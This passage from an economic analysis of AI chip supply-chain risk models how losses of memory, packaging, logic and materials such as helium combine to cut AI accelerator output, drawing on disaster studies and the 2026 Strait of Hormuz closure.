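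The same analysts described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers could fill. If TSMC plans this way, spare capacity in either wafer production or packaging is unlikely to last long, and both can become scarce at nearly the same time.

That seems to have happened. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported that N3, the newer 2-nanometre process and CoWoS were all in short supply by September. In October, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) described waits of up to eight months for chipmaking equipment, up from three to six months. Testing had also become a constraint. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly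 take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

Meanwhile, packaging output was growing quickly. Epoch AI used estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Estimates for 2026 and 2027 disagree. Tom's Hardware cites over 106,000 a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* cites over 130,000 and 200,000. Capacity would roughly double in a year on the Tom's Hardware figures but grow by about half on Asianet Newsable's, so the choice of source makes a large difference to a model's baseline.

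The 2026 shortage came from growing demand, so it is not a supply shock. A modeller who entered it as a shock would count it twice if the model's compute trend already allowed for limited chip production. The shortage still matters to a portfolio model because it uses up slack, so a later fire or export ban would reduce AI chip output sooner.

Memory makers expect the memory shortage to last for years. In October 2026 Samsung said it had already allocated all its HBM4 for 2027, and that the shortage would worsen that year and continue in 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* points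 out that these companies have an interest in talking up future profits, so their forecasts need support from other evidence.

Memory prices provide some evidence of scarcity. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce, reported by IntuitionLabs. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect HBM supply to meet about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. CNews reports a larger gap, with demand at about twice supply. Demand depends on price, so these ratios are a poor measure of how many more accelerators anyone could have built.

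Memory makers also have less ordinary DRAM production left to switch to HBM. Engadget reports that AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, and that HBM could rise from 20% of DRAM production to nearly 30% in 2027. Long-term contracts make part of the remainder harder to redirect in an emergency. Samsung's agreements cover 60% to 70% of its capacity, and its customers now include makers of phones and car electronics.

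Reports disagree about how much memory SK Hynix has left to sell. CNews says the company's production is practically sold out until 2029, whereas Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* says long-term deals cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. If the lower figure is right, AI companies could still outbid other buyers for a substantial amount of memory.

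A forecast that runs to 2040 should let slack vary rather than set it to zero throughout. The memory glut of 2023 turned into a severe shortage within three years. New factories will eventually open, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) identifies a risk of future overcapacity.

### Starting values for a portfolio model

The table below gives starting values for each input. The fifth column gives the time from the cutoff to the fall in AI chip shipments, excluding stocks and installation time. These times come from Epoch AI's lags. The HBM figure is a minimum because chipmakers must buy the memory before packaging begins.

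Stocks are the largest gap in the public data. Nvidia and AMD publish the dollar value of their inventories but not how many weeks' supply of HBM or logic dies they hold. A modeller should give unknown stocks a wide range, because setting them to zero would make every shock take effect too soon in the model.

Replacement times assume that a plant is gone for good. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says a new chip plant takes at least two years to build and equip. Some take longer; Root.cz reports that one of SK Hynix's planned factories will not open until 2030. After a disaster, many firms would order the same equipment at once, so two years is best read as a lower bound. For tungsten, the table uses Akimitsu's general figure for building a mine at a known deposit.

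| Input | AI's share | Main supplier and country | Stocks held | How soon a cutoff is felt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Over 90% by value (2025) | SK Hynix, South Korea (57%) | Unknown | At least 8 weeks | At least 2 years |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | Over 90% (2025) | TSMC, Taiwan (90%) | Unknown | About 8 weeks | Unknown; equipment alone takes up to 8 months |
| Advanced logic | About 12% of 3–5 nm (2025); just under 60% of N3 (2026) | TSMC, Taiwan (about 90%) | Unknown | About 16 weeks | At least 2 years |
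| EUV lithography | Unknown | ASML, Netherlands (100%) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Materials: gallium | Unknown | Producers in China (99%) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; no new mine needed |
| Materials: tungsten | Unknown | Producers in China (79%) | Unknown | Unknown | 4–5 years for a mine; refining unknown |

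## How losses combine when any one input can limit output

Even if a modeller knows that AI chips use 90% of the supply of one input and 12% of another, they still need a rule for how much a loss of either input reduces AI chip output. The simplest is the weakest-link rule, which assumes that the scarcest input limits output, so more of the others does not help.

### The weakest-link rule

Suppose the world normally produces 100 units of an input each month, AI chips use 90 of them, and a fire cuts production by 30 units. AI chipmakers can then get at most 70 units, even if they outbid every other buyer, so they can make at most 70/90, or 78%, of their normal output. If they normally used only 12 units, the remaining 70 would cover their needs almost six times over.

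By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, AI chips use 90% of packaging supply (rounded down here from "over 90%") and 12% of advanced logic supply. A 30% loss of packaging therefore cuts AI chip output to 78% of its previous level, while a 30% loss of logic doesn't reduce it.

In general, let *L*ᵢ be the fraction of input *i* that is missing and *u*ᵢ the share of its normal supply that goes into AI chips. A fraction 1 − *L*ᵢ of the supply remains. If AI chipmakers have first call on it, meaning that other buyers get only what they leave, it can support (1 − *L*ᵢ)/*u*ᵢ of their normal output. Values above 1 count as 1. Every chip needs every input in fixed proportions, so the lowest value decides the result:

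surviving share of AI output = the minimum over all inputs *i* of min(1, (1 − *L*ᵢ)/*u*ᵢ)

An input starts to limit output once its loss exceeds its slack, which here is 1 − *u*ᵢ. After that, each further percentage point of loss reduces AI output by 1/*u*ᵢ percentage points, or 1.1 points for packaging and 8.3 for logic.

The first-call assumption favors AI chipmakers. If each buyer instead lost supply in proportion to its normal use, a 30% loss of either input would leave 70% of AI output. But AI chipmakers could make up for lost logic wafers without outbidding every other buyer. With 70 of every 100 wafers left, a proportional share would give them 8.4 of the 12 they need, and they could get the other 3.6 by buying about 6% of the wafers left to phone and computer makers.

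AI chips will use an estimated 60% of the capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, in 2026. If they had first claim on whatever capacity remained, a 30% loss of N3 that year would not reduce their output. In 2027, when their share is expected to reach 86%, the same loss would cut their output to 81% of its normal level.

### Taiwan under the rule

A simple way to apply the rule to Taiwan is to remove the 92% of logic fabrication that Akimitsu places on the island and the 90% of CoWoS packaging that belongs to TSMC. Of every 100 logic wafers, 8 would remain. AI chips normally use 12, so the loss of logic alone would leave at most 67% of normal AI output. AI chips also normally use 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity, and only 10% would remain. Packaging is therefore the binding input, and total AI output would fall to 11% of normal.

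The 67% is an upper limit that nobody would reach quickly. It requires phone and computer makers to give up every surviving wafer, and those wafers to suit AI chips. Engineers would have to adapt a design made for TSMC's process before Samsung or Intel could manufacture it. But packaging would be so scarce that AI chipmakers could use only 1.3 of the 8 surviving wafers anyway. Logic would limit output only if fewer than one in six of the surviving wafers suited AI designs. That could well happen in the first months, before engineers had adapted the designs.

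The 11% figure could be too high or too low. Part of the remaining tenth of packaging capacity may also be in Taiwan, since ASE, which does some of this work for TSMC, is Taiwanese. But the CoWoS figures leave out Intel's rival technique, which could package some designs after engineers adapted them.

AI's share of logic production also affects which of the two inputs limits output. If 92% of N3 production disappeared, the surviving wafers would support 13% of AI output at the 2026 share and 9% at the 2027 share. At the 2025 shares, enough packaging plants outside Taiwan could have raised surviving output from 11% to as much as 67%. At the 2027 share, they would not raise it unless there were also more wafer plants abroad.

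### Losses at the same time

If 30% of memory and 20% of packaging capacity are missing in the same months, the memory loss alone would reduce AI output by 22% and the packaging loss alone by 11%. Together they would reduce it by 22%, because the chips that couldn't be packaged would have lacked memory anyway. A modeller who added the two losses would get a fall of 33%.

Losses of the same input add up, and together they can reduce output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose accidents at two HBM makers each remove 8% of world supply. Either loss alone is smaller than the 10% that other buyers use, so AI output doesn't fall. Together they remove 16%, which cuts AI output to 93% of its normal level. A model therefore has to add up the losses within each input before comparing the inputs.

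Baqaee and Farhi (2019) draw a similar distinction between firms and industries in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, a theoretical study of how a shock to one industry affects the whole economy. Firms can mostly replace others in the same industry, but one industry mostly cannot replace another. Losing a firm therefore tends to do less damage than its size suggests, and losing an industry tends to do more.

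Replacing a lost supplier still raises a manufacturer's costs. Baqaee (2025) reports in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that when Belgian manufacturers lost suppliers accounting for 1% of their variable costs, their cost per unit rose by about 0.3%. In a perfectly competitive market, it would not have risen. An AI chipmaker that loses a memory supplier probably finds it harder to switch than the average manufacturer does, because it has to test the replacement memory with its processor before it can ship.

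### Losses one after another

The weakest-link rule applies to each period separately, so losses in different periods add up. A 30% loss of packaging that lasts three months reduces output over those months by 22%, or two-thirds of a month's output. A 30% loss of memory in the same three months adds nothing to that total, but if it comes in the following three months, it can double the total to one and a third months' output.

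Whether the loss doubles depends on which input fails first, because chipmakers can store memory but not packaging capacity. If packaging fails first, memory keeps arriving at the normal rate and the unused part accumulates. After three months, the stockpile holds two-thirds of a month's supply, exactly enough to cover the memory loss that follows. If memory fails first, the packaging lines stand partly idle, and chipmakers cannot save the unused capacity for the next quarter. The stockpile builds up only if AI chipmakers keep paying for memory they cannot use yet and memory makers do not switch their lines to ordinary DRAM.

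AI chipmakers can recover some of the lost output later. If they had priority on all the world's packaging capacity, they could run at 111% of their normal rate once the lines reopened and make up two-thirds of a month's output in six months. They would need stored logic dies and memory to do this, and other users of packaging would get none during those six months.

A portfolio model therefore has to track shocks month by month. Adding up the year's losses regardless of timing overstates the damage from shocks that coincide, as they would in a war, while counting only the largest loss understates the damage from shocks that follow one another.

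### Stocks and production lags

Stocks can completely absorb a short or partial loss. Suppose AI chipmakers hold enough HBM for four weeks of normal production. If 30% of world supply disappears, they are short of 22% of what they need, so the stock lasts 18 weeks. They lose no output in a 13-week disruption and less than two weeks' output in a 26-week one. If supply stops completely, the stock lasts only four weeks, and they lose nine weeks' output in a 13-week stoppage.

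The stock also has to last until the chipmakers can rebuild it. A 13-week loss of 30% would use up 2.9 of the four weeks' stock without reducing output. If the same disruption happened again straight afterwards, it would use up the remaining 1.1 weeks and reduce output by 1.8 weeks' worth. A model that assumes a full stock before every shock would leave out this loss.

A production lag delays a loss without reducing it. With the 16-week lag for logic, a six-week stoppage at the wafer plants causes a six-week gap in shipments that begins about 16 weeks after the plants close. Buyers can use that time to look for other supplies. An accident that ruins half-finished wafers does more harm than a stoppage alone, because the plant also loses the weeks of work already in them.

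The larger of two losses can decide the total even when the two would reach shipments at different times. Suppose an earthquake closes wafer plants and packaging lines for the same six weeks. The packaging closure causes a gap in shipments from week 8 to week 14, and the missing wafers would cause another from week 16 to week 22. But while packaging is closed, six weeks' worth of finished dies from before the earthquake pile up in front of it, enough to keep the packaging lines busy when the missing wafers would have arrived. Shipments therefore lose six weeks in total.

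### When losses multiply

In Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, losses at different steps multiply. The title refers to the seals that made the space shuttle Challenger explode, although it had thousands of other components. Kremer gives each worker a quality *q*, the share of the product's value that can be expected to survive that worker's task. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

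*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *nB*

where *n* is the number of tasks and *B* is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Ten tasks at 95% each leave 60% of the value. A chip that goes through a thousand steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, has a 37% chance of working at the end. More workers cannot make up for worse ones, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

If two steps each lose 10%, Kremer's formula leaves 81% of output and the weakest-link rule leaves 90% (ignoring slack). The rule that applies to a faulty batch of chips depends on when someone finds the fault. If the plant tests its dies and throws out the bad ones before packaging, it loses only logic dies, and slack in logic may cover the loss. If the fault appears only after packaging, the bad die has also used packaging capacity and ruined good memory. When hidden die faults ruin 10% of finished packages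 and packaging mistakes independently ruin 10%, 81% survive, as in Kremer's formula.

Kremer also finds that when production happens in stages, the most skilled workers end up in the later ones, where a mistake destroys more valuable goods. Similarly, a lower success rate at packaging wastes scarce memory, while the same drop at the wafer stage wastes only wafers. A portfolio model should therefore treat contamination and manufacturing faults as lower success rates, and export bans and closed ports as missing quantities.

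### A little substitution

Both formulas assume that nothing can replace a missing input, but chipmakers usually have some room to adapt. For example, they could ship accelerators with shorter memory stacks. If each chip used 20% less HBM, a supply that would otherwise support 78% of normal output could support 97%, although each chip would be less useful for large models.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is zero, producers use the inputs in fixed proportions regardless of price. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) defines weak links as tasks with an elasticity below one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses the idea mainly to explain why AI may speed up economic growth only slowly, because people still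 have to do some of the tasks and those limit the gains from the rest. He adds that damage to a single link can cause large losses for the same reason.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers the whole range. If *x*ᵢ is the amount of input *i* available, relative to normal, and *w*ᵢ is its share of costs, then output relative to normal is

*Y* = (*w*₁*x*₁ʳ + *w*₂*x*₂ʳ + …)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

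As σ approaches zero, *Y* approaches the smallest *x*ᵢ, which is the weakest-link rule. At σ = 1 the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, a product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its cost share. As σ grows without limit, *Y* becomes a weighted average, and a surplus of one input fully makes up for a shortage of another.

The table applies the function to the two packaging losses. It assumes that packaging makes up 20% of the cost of a chip, a round number for illustration, and that AI chipmakers get priority for the remaining supply.

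| Elasticity of substitution | AI output after losing 30% of packaging | AI output after losing 90% of packaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest-link rule) | 78% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 38% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 95% | 64% |

An elasticity of 0.1 halves the damage from the 30% loss, from 22% of output to 11%. It barely reduces the damage from the loss of Taiwan, because at this elasticity and cost share, output cannot exceed about 1.2 times the surviving fraction of the input, however plentiful everything else is. Using the strict weakest-link rule may therefore considerably exaggerate the damage from partial shocks, but give about the right estimate for the loss of Taiwan.

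Substitution also changes how simultaneous losses combine. Suppose memory has the same 20% cost share and also loses 30% of its supply. With an elasticity of 0.1, output falls from 89% to 85%, whereas under the strict rule the second loss would not reduce output further. The combined loss is still well below the sum of the two losses.

The CES function is less reliable for cheap materials. At a given elasticity, it implies that losing an input does less harm when the input's cost share is smaller, but losing a cheap chemical can stop production. For photoresist or a high-purity gas, an elasticity very close to zero is a safer starting point, and the cost share then makes little difference.

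### Why large losses hurt more than in proportion

Cost shares would be enough to estimate lost output if every shock were small. Under Hulten's theorem, a small loss of productivity in one industry reduces total output by the size of the loss times the industry's sales as a share of the economy. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of American GDP. The theorem therefore implies the same loss of output from a small shock to either, but losing a large part of the electricity supply would do far more harm than losing a large part of Walmart.

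When buyers can't easily do without an input, its share of spending rises as it becomes scarce, because they bid its price up by proportionally more than its quantity has fallen. Each further unit lost then reduces output by more than the one before. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks reduced supply by 13% relative to its trend. Multiplying that loss by oil's original share gives a 0.23% fall in world output. Using the average of the shares before and after the shock gives 0.61%, almost three times as much.

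They also simulated the American economy with 88 industries and random shocks that were equally likely to be good or bad. With hardly any substitution between materials and no movement of workers between industries, bad shocks reduced output more than good shocks raised it. This asymmetry lowered average output by about 1.3% over four-year periods. The distribution of outcomes also had a long tail of severe losses, even though the distribution of shocks did not. The tail disappeared when the simulation used elasticities close to one.

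A similar asymmetry makes it risky to replace a possible shock with its average. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing half the world's packaging capacity for a year. The average loss is 5% of capacity, which slack can absorb, so a modeller who subtracted 5% in every run would find no effect on AI output. But if the loss happens, AI output falls by 44%, which makes the average loss of output 4.4%. A timeline model that includes supply shocks only as slightly slower growth in chip production can miss almost all of the damage.

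The oil estimate comes from a model of an efficient, competitive economy, but the chip supply chain has long-term contracts and isn't perfectly competitive. Baqaee notes that when firms have market power, an industry's sales no longer measure what its output is worth to its customers. The chip industry, with one maker of EUV machines and three makers of HBM, is a clear case. But the conclusion that damage grows faster than the loss doesn't depend on competition, because it also follows from the fact that a chip needs all its parts.

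### How the elasticity changes with time

In the first weeks of a shortage, chipmakers can do little except use stocks and outbid other buyers. Over months they can redesign a package or qualify a new supplier, and over years they can build plants. The elasticity therefore rises with time. A model that fixed it at a low value would exaggerate the effect of a three-year disruption, and one that fixed it at a high value would understate the effect of a three-month one.

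Producers can also adapt by moving workers and equipment to the input that has become scarce. Baqaee and Farhi show that even when an economy needs its goods in almost fixed proportions, the damage stays moderate if labour can move freely to producing the scarce ones. In their simplest model, at an elasticity of 0.1, the damage beyond what Hulten's theorem predicts is roughly ten times as large when labour cannot move as when it can. They consider the model without labour movement more realistic in the short run and the one with it better for the medium and long run.

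Producers in the chip supply chain can shift more capacity to some inputs than to others. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but no other company could convert a factory to make ASML's lithography machines within the period most forecasts cover. A portfolio model should therefore give each input its own elasticity, which starts low and rises at a rate specific to that input.

Theory cannot determine those values. Baqaee and Farhi use earlier estimates to set the elasticity between materials at 0.001, which is nearly the weakest-link rule, but those estimates describe broad industries over a year or more. Changes in spending could give a more specific estimate. In the CES function with fixed supplies, a 10% fall in the supply of an input raises spending on it, relative to the others, by about 11% if the elasticity is 0.5 and multiplies it by about 2.6 if the elasticity is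 0.1. The method needs a case in which supply fell while demand stayed steady, because a rise in demand also pushes up prices, as it did for memory in 2026. Long-term contracts can also hide the effect by holding prices down while some buyers go without.

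## What actual disruptions did to output

Economists have used natural disasters to measure how well manufacturers cope when they can't get a part. Disasters are close to ideal for this because they cut supply without warning and have little effect on demand in distant markets.

### Disasters as experiments

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut Japanese manufacturing output by about 15 percentage points in a month, and output stayed below trend until July. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) measured how well US factories could manage without Japanese parts. They linked customs records to US Census data and followed the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Japanese inputs made up about 22% of these subsidiaries' costs, compared with 1% for other firms. They compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals, reweighted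 to match them in size and industry. The Census has no monthly output figures, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

The subsidiaries' parts imports and output fell at the same time and by about the same percentage. At the worst point, in May 2011, output was 53% below trend. Production at Japanese carmakers' North American plants, measured without the proxy, dropped 59% in the same month and returned to normal by about September.

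The weakest-link rule predicts that output will fall as much as the supply of parts. But the same would happen at a firm that could shed workers as fast as it lost parts, even if it could easily substitute one input for another. Boehm and colleagues found that the firms did not significantly adjust their American workforce, so the equal fall suggests that they could substitute very little.

They then estimated elasticities of substitution for 550 firms by comparing the six months before the earthquake with the six months after. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between all materials and the firm's own labour and equipment. For other firms that used Japanese inputs, the elasticity between materials was 0.4 to 0.6.

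These figures can replace the guesses in the packaging example, where a 30% loss left 78% of AI chip output under the strict rule. If packaging is 20% of a chip's cost, the same loss leaves 93% of output with an elasticity of 0.2 and 82% with an elasticity of 0.03. The lower elasticity probably fits better, because packaging is equipment and labour applied to dies and memory, and more dies cannot replace a packaging line.

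*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) measures the same earthquake's effects within Japan. It uses a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of roughly half of Japan's firms to compare firms with trading partners in the disaster area to firms further away in the supply network. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area, 3.1 points lower for firms with a customer there, and 2.8 points lower for firms whose suppliers had a supplier there.

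The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, yet the economists estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off national growth. In a version of their model without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss was 0.21 points.

Carvalho and colleagues also estimated that a firm's various material inputs were weak substitutes for one another, with an elasticity somewhat above one. Time probably explains part of the gap between that estimate and 0.2. They measured a year rather than six months, and in an early version of the study they found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to start trading with new partners. The samples also differ, since the Japanese data cover every sector, whereas much of what a Japanese company's American plant imports comes from within the same company. An AI chipmaker is more like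 the American plant, because it designs its processor around a particular memory stack and packaging process.

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) tested what makes a supplier hard to replace. It covered 2,051 listed companies that other firms had named as major customers. The 41 disasters it studied struck the United States from 1978 to 2013, and each lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. The study left out suppliers within 300 miles of the customer, so that a single disaster was unlikely to hit both.

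When a disaster struck a supplier's home county, the customer's sales growth over the next year fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, although the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. The fall was significant only if the supplier made a specialized product, as judged by whether it sold differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. Each dollar of sales lost by suppliers led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers.

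Sales did not rise above trend afterwards to make up for the loss. That counts against assuming AI chipmakers would recover lost output, although a company with a long queue of orders has more reason to catch up than the average listed firm.

HBM, advanced packaging and EUV machines are highly specialized. An industrial gas is closer to a commodity, so a buyer who loses one source can often pay more to buy from another. A war in 2026 tested how well this protected chipmakers.

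### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, stopped. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest natural gas facility, which produces helium as a by-product. Ceasefires in April and June brought little relief. In July, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relaying a Bloomberg report, said shipments had stalled again. The strait was still effectively closed in October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, and Qatar had said that Ras Laffan would need at least three years to return to full operation.

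Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and to keep other gases away from them. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?*, published on 10 April 2026, forecast what would happen if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. The closure had blocked about a third of the world's helium and 20% of its liquefied natural gas. It also threatened data centres in the Gulf states and those states' investment in AI. A single closure therefore affected AI in at least four ways, at different speeds.

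Gas matters because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from it, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Epoch AI calculated that TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 and paid about $3 billion for it, less than 3% of its revenue. It judged that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. Rationing was a more plausible danger than higher prices, but Epoch AI expected both governments to cut off other industries before chip plants.

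The effect on data centres was less certain. Existing ones would keep running, because electricity costs far less than the computing they sell. But a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could end a planned project in Europe or Asia. In the Gulf, Iranian attacks had already interrupted service at Amazon data centres, and Iran had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that was eventually meant to reach five gigawatts.

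Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment the most important direct effect. It estimated that the Gulf states put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total capital spending on AI might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. A timeline model that covers only chip production would omit both the data centres and the investment.

Epoch AI forecast that AI chip output would hold steady despite the helium disruption because chipmakers could outbid other helium users. It cited experts interviewed by the New York Times, but said it knew too little about helium to be very confident.

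The slack calculation from the previous section gives the same answer. The chip industry uses an estimated 20% to 24% of the world's helium. If a third of supply were lost, the remaining two-thirds would cover the industry's needs about three times over, provided chipmakers got priority over all other users.

The real slack was smaller. A former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide said in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that Asian chip industries traditionally had only two qualified sources, Qatar and Exxon in the United States. The United States produces about a third of the world's helium, so if chipmakers everywhere could use only American helium, they would need 60% to 72% of US output. Taiwan was particularly exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao,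 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

### How the forecast turned out

By early November, more than eight months after the closure, there were no reports of a chip plant shutting down for lack of helium. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any. Earlier in the year, SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. South Korea claimed in the spring that it had enough helium to last through June, so its chipmakers have either found other supplies since then or had more than the country claimed.

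Other buyers did lose out, roughly as one would expect if chipmakers were outbidding them. CBS News reported in October that helium spot prices had tripled and that American helium exports had risen by 70%, mostly to supply countries that make chips. Meanwhile, a supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, so its staff had to decide which of their research magnets to sacrifice.

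Price alone did not determine who got helium, though. Suppliers put many customers on "allocation", which limits each one to a share of its past use. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota firm that makes chips for cars and the military, had three suppliers, and one of them restricted its deliveries. Allocation resembles the proportional rule from the previous section more than the first-call rule, and it is hardest on growing buyers such as Polar, which was planning to double its output.

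Epoch AI's forecast for chip production has therefore held so far, apparently for the reason it gave. The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of a lack of reported problems and assurances from a company that has an interest in reassuring its customers. Chipmakers and gas suppliers have also been drawing on stocks, so some of the shortage may still be to come. The forecast about Gulf investment is harder to check, because a data centre that is never built doesn't show up as a gap in chip shipments.

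Chipmakers were able to outbid other helium buyers because they use less than a quarter of the supply and can afford several times the normal price. Outbidding would help much less with HBM or CoWoS, where AI chipmakers would mostly be bidding against each other. Their success with helium in 2026 is therefore good evidence about materials with many users outside the chip industry, but weak evidence about the rest of the supply chain.

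### Other disruptions since 2024

The table lists Hormuz and five other events from January 2024 to October 2026 that interrupted an input to the chip industry. The last column covers losses that a company or government publicly reported.

| Event | Trigger | Duration | Known loss of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hualien, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | Up to three days at TSMC | None reported separately; some wafers scrapped |
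| Spruce Pine, North Carolina, September 2024 | Hurricane Helene | About two weeks | None |
| Gallium and germanium, December 2024 | Chinese export ban against the United States | About 11 months, then suspended | None |
| Southern Taiwan, January 2025 | Earthquake | A few days | None reported separately; some wafers scrapped |
| Nexperia, October 2025 | Dutch government intervention, then a Chinese export ban | About five weeks at its strictest | None |
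| Strait of Hormuz, February 2026 | War | Over eight months and continuing | None |

The two earthquakes came closest to cutting AI chip output, because they struck TSMC directly. After the Hualien earthquake, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and the rest within three days. It estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion and expected to make up most of the missing production in the same quarter. The weaker earthquake of January 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion. Each loss was less than 1% of the company's revenue for the quarter.

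Spruce Pine supplies most of the world's purest quartz, which manufacturers use to make the crucibles that hold molten silicon. Flooding there raised concern because there are few other sources, but the larger of the two mining companies restarted within about two weeks, and crucibles and wafers can be stored.

China's ban on gallium and germanium lasted much longer, but it applied only to the United States, and most advanced chips are made elsewhere. AI processors also need little gallium.

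Nexperia makes simple transistors and diodes, many of them for cars. The Dutch government took control of the company in a dispute over its Chinese owner, and China then blocked exports from the plant that packages most of its products. Honda and other carmakers had to cut production because they lacked these cheap parts. The case clearly illustrates the weakest-link rule, but this count excludes it because the lost output was in the car industry.

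Neither Japan's 2019 curbs on exports of chip chemicals to South Korea nor the 2022 scare over Ukrainian neon stopped production at the leading chipmakers.

### Shortages without a shock

The shortage of glass cloth in 2025 and 2026 does not belong in the table because no accident or export ban cut production. The cloth is a special glass fabric that barely expands when heated, and it reinforces the base that chip packages sit on. One Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of it, and orders for AI hardware grew faster than Nittobo could add furnaces.

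Prices rise both when supply falls and when demand grows faster than supply, so a modeller has to look at quantities to distinguish the two kinds of shortage. In 2026 less helium was for sale than the year before, whereas the output of CoWoS packaging and HBM kept growing even though both were in short supply.

The two kinds can overlap, because a supply scare makes buyers order extra for safety, which adds a demand shortage to the original loss.

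### From a count to a hazard rate

Six events in 34 months give a hazard rate of 2.1 a year. The rate falls quickly as the definition of a shock becomes stricter. The ranges below are 90% confidence intervals, assuming that events occur independently and at a constant rate.

| What counts as a shock | Events | Rate per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any interruption to a chip industry input | 6 | 2.1 | 0.9–4.2 |
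| Lost production at a company that makes AI chips or their parts | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1–2.2 |
| Loss of at least 30% of world supply of an input for at least six months | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02–1.7 |
| Reported loss of AI chips | 0 | 0 | 0–1.1 |

The first row also depends on what counts as one event. China restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025 and announced wider controls that October. Adding those as separate events would raise the count to eight and the rate to 2.8 a year. The Hormuz disruption counts once, although it cut off both helium and gas. A modeller who entered the two separately would have to make them occur together.

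The third row is the most useful for a portfolio model because it specifies both a size and a duration. Its only event is the loss of Qatari helium. The simple portfolio model at the start, which has four shocks that each have a 10% chance per year, predicts an average of 1.1 shocks in 34 months, and one happened. This match is only weak evidence for the model, because one event is also compatible with a rate of one every 50 years or five every three years.

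The bottom row measures the loss that actually delays a milestone, so it would suit a timeline model best if it covered a longer period. Its 34 months without a loss can't rule out even a rate of one loss a year, because at that rate a period this long would pass without one about 6% of the time.

Some triggers have better evidence. Carvalho and colleagues combined their model of the Japanese economy with official maps of earthquake risk to estimate the effect of an expected earthquake in the Tokai region, a centre of Japanese manufacturing. They estimated a chance of over 50% that an earthquake there would take 0.48 percentage points off national growth within 30 years, and a chance of over 10% that the loss would be up to 2.17 points. Spread evenly over the 30 years, those are yearly chances of about 2.3% and 0.35%. A modeller could estimate earthquake risk in Taiwan the same way, using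 geological evidence that goes back much further than the AI chip industry. There is no equivalent evidence for export bans and wars, and half of the events in the first table were government decisions or acts of war.

### Why the next shock may cost more

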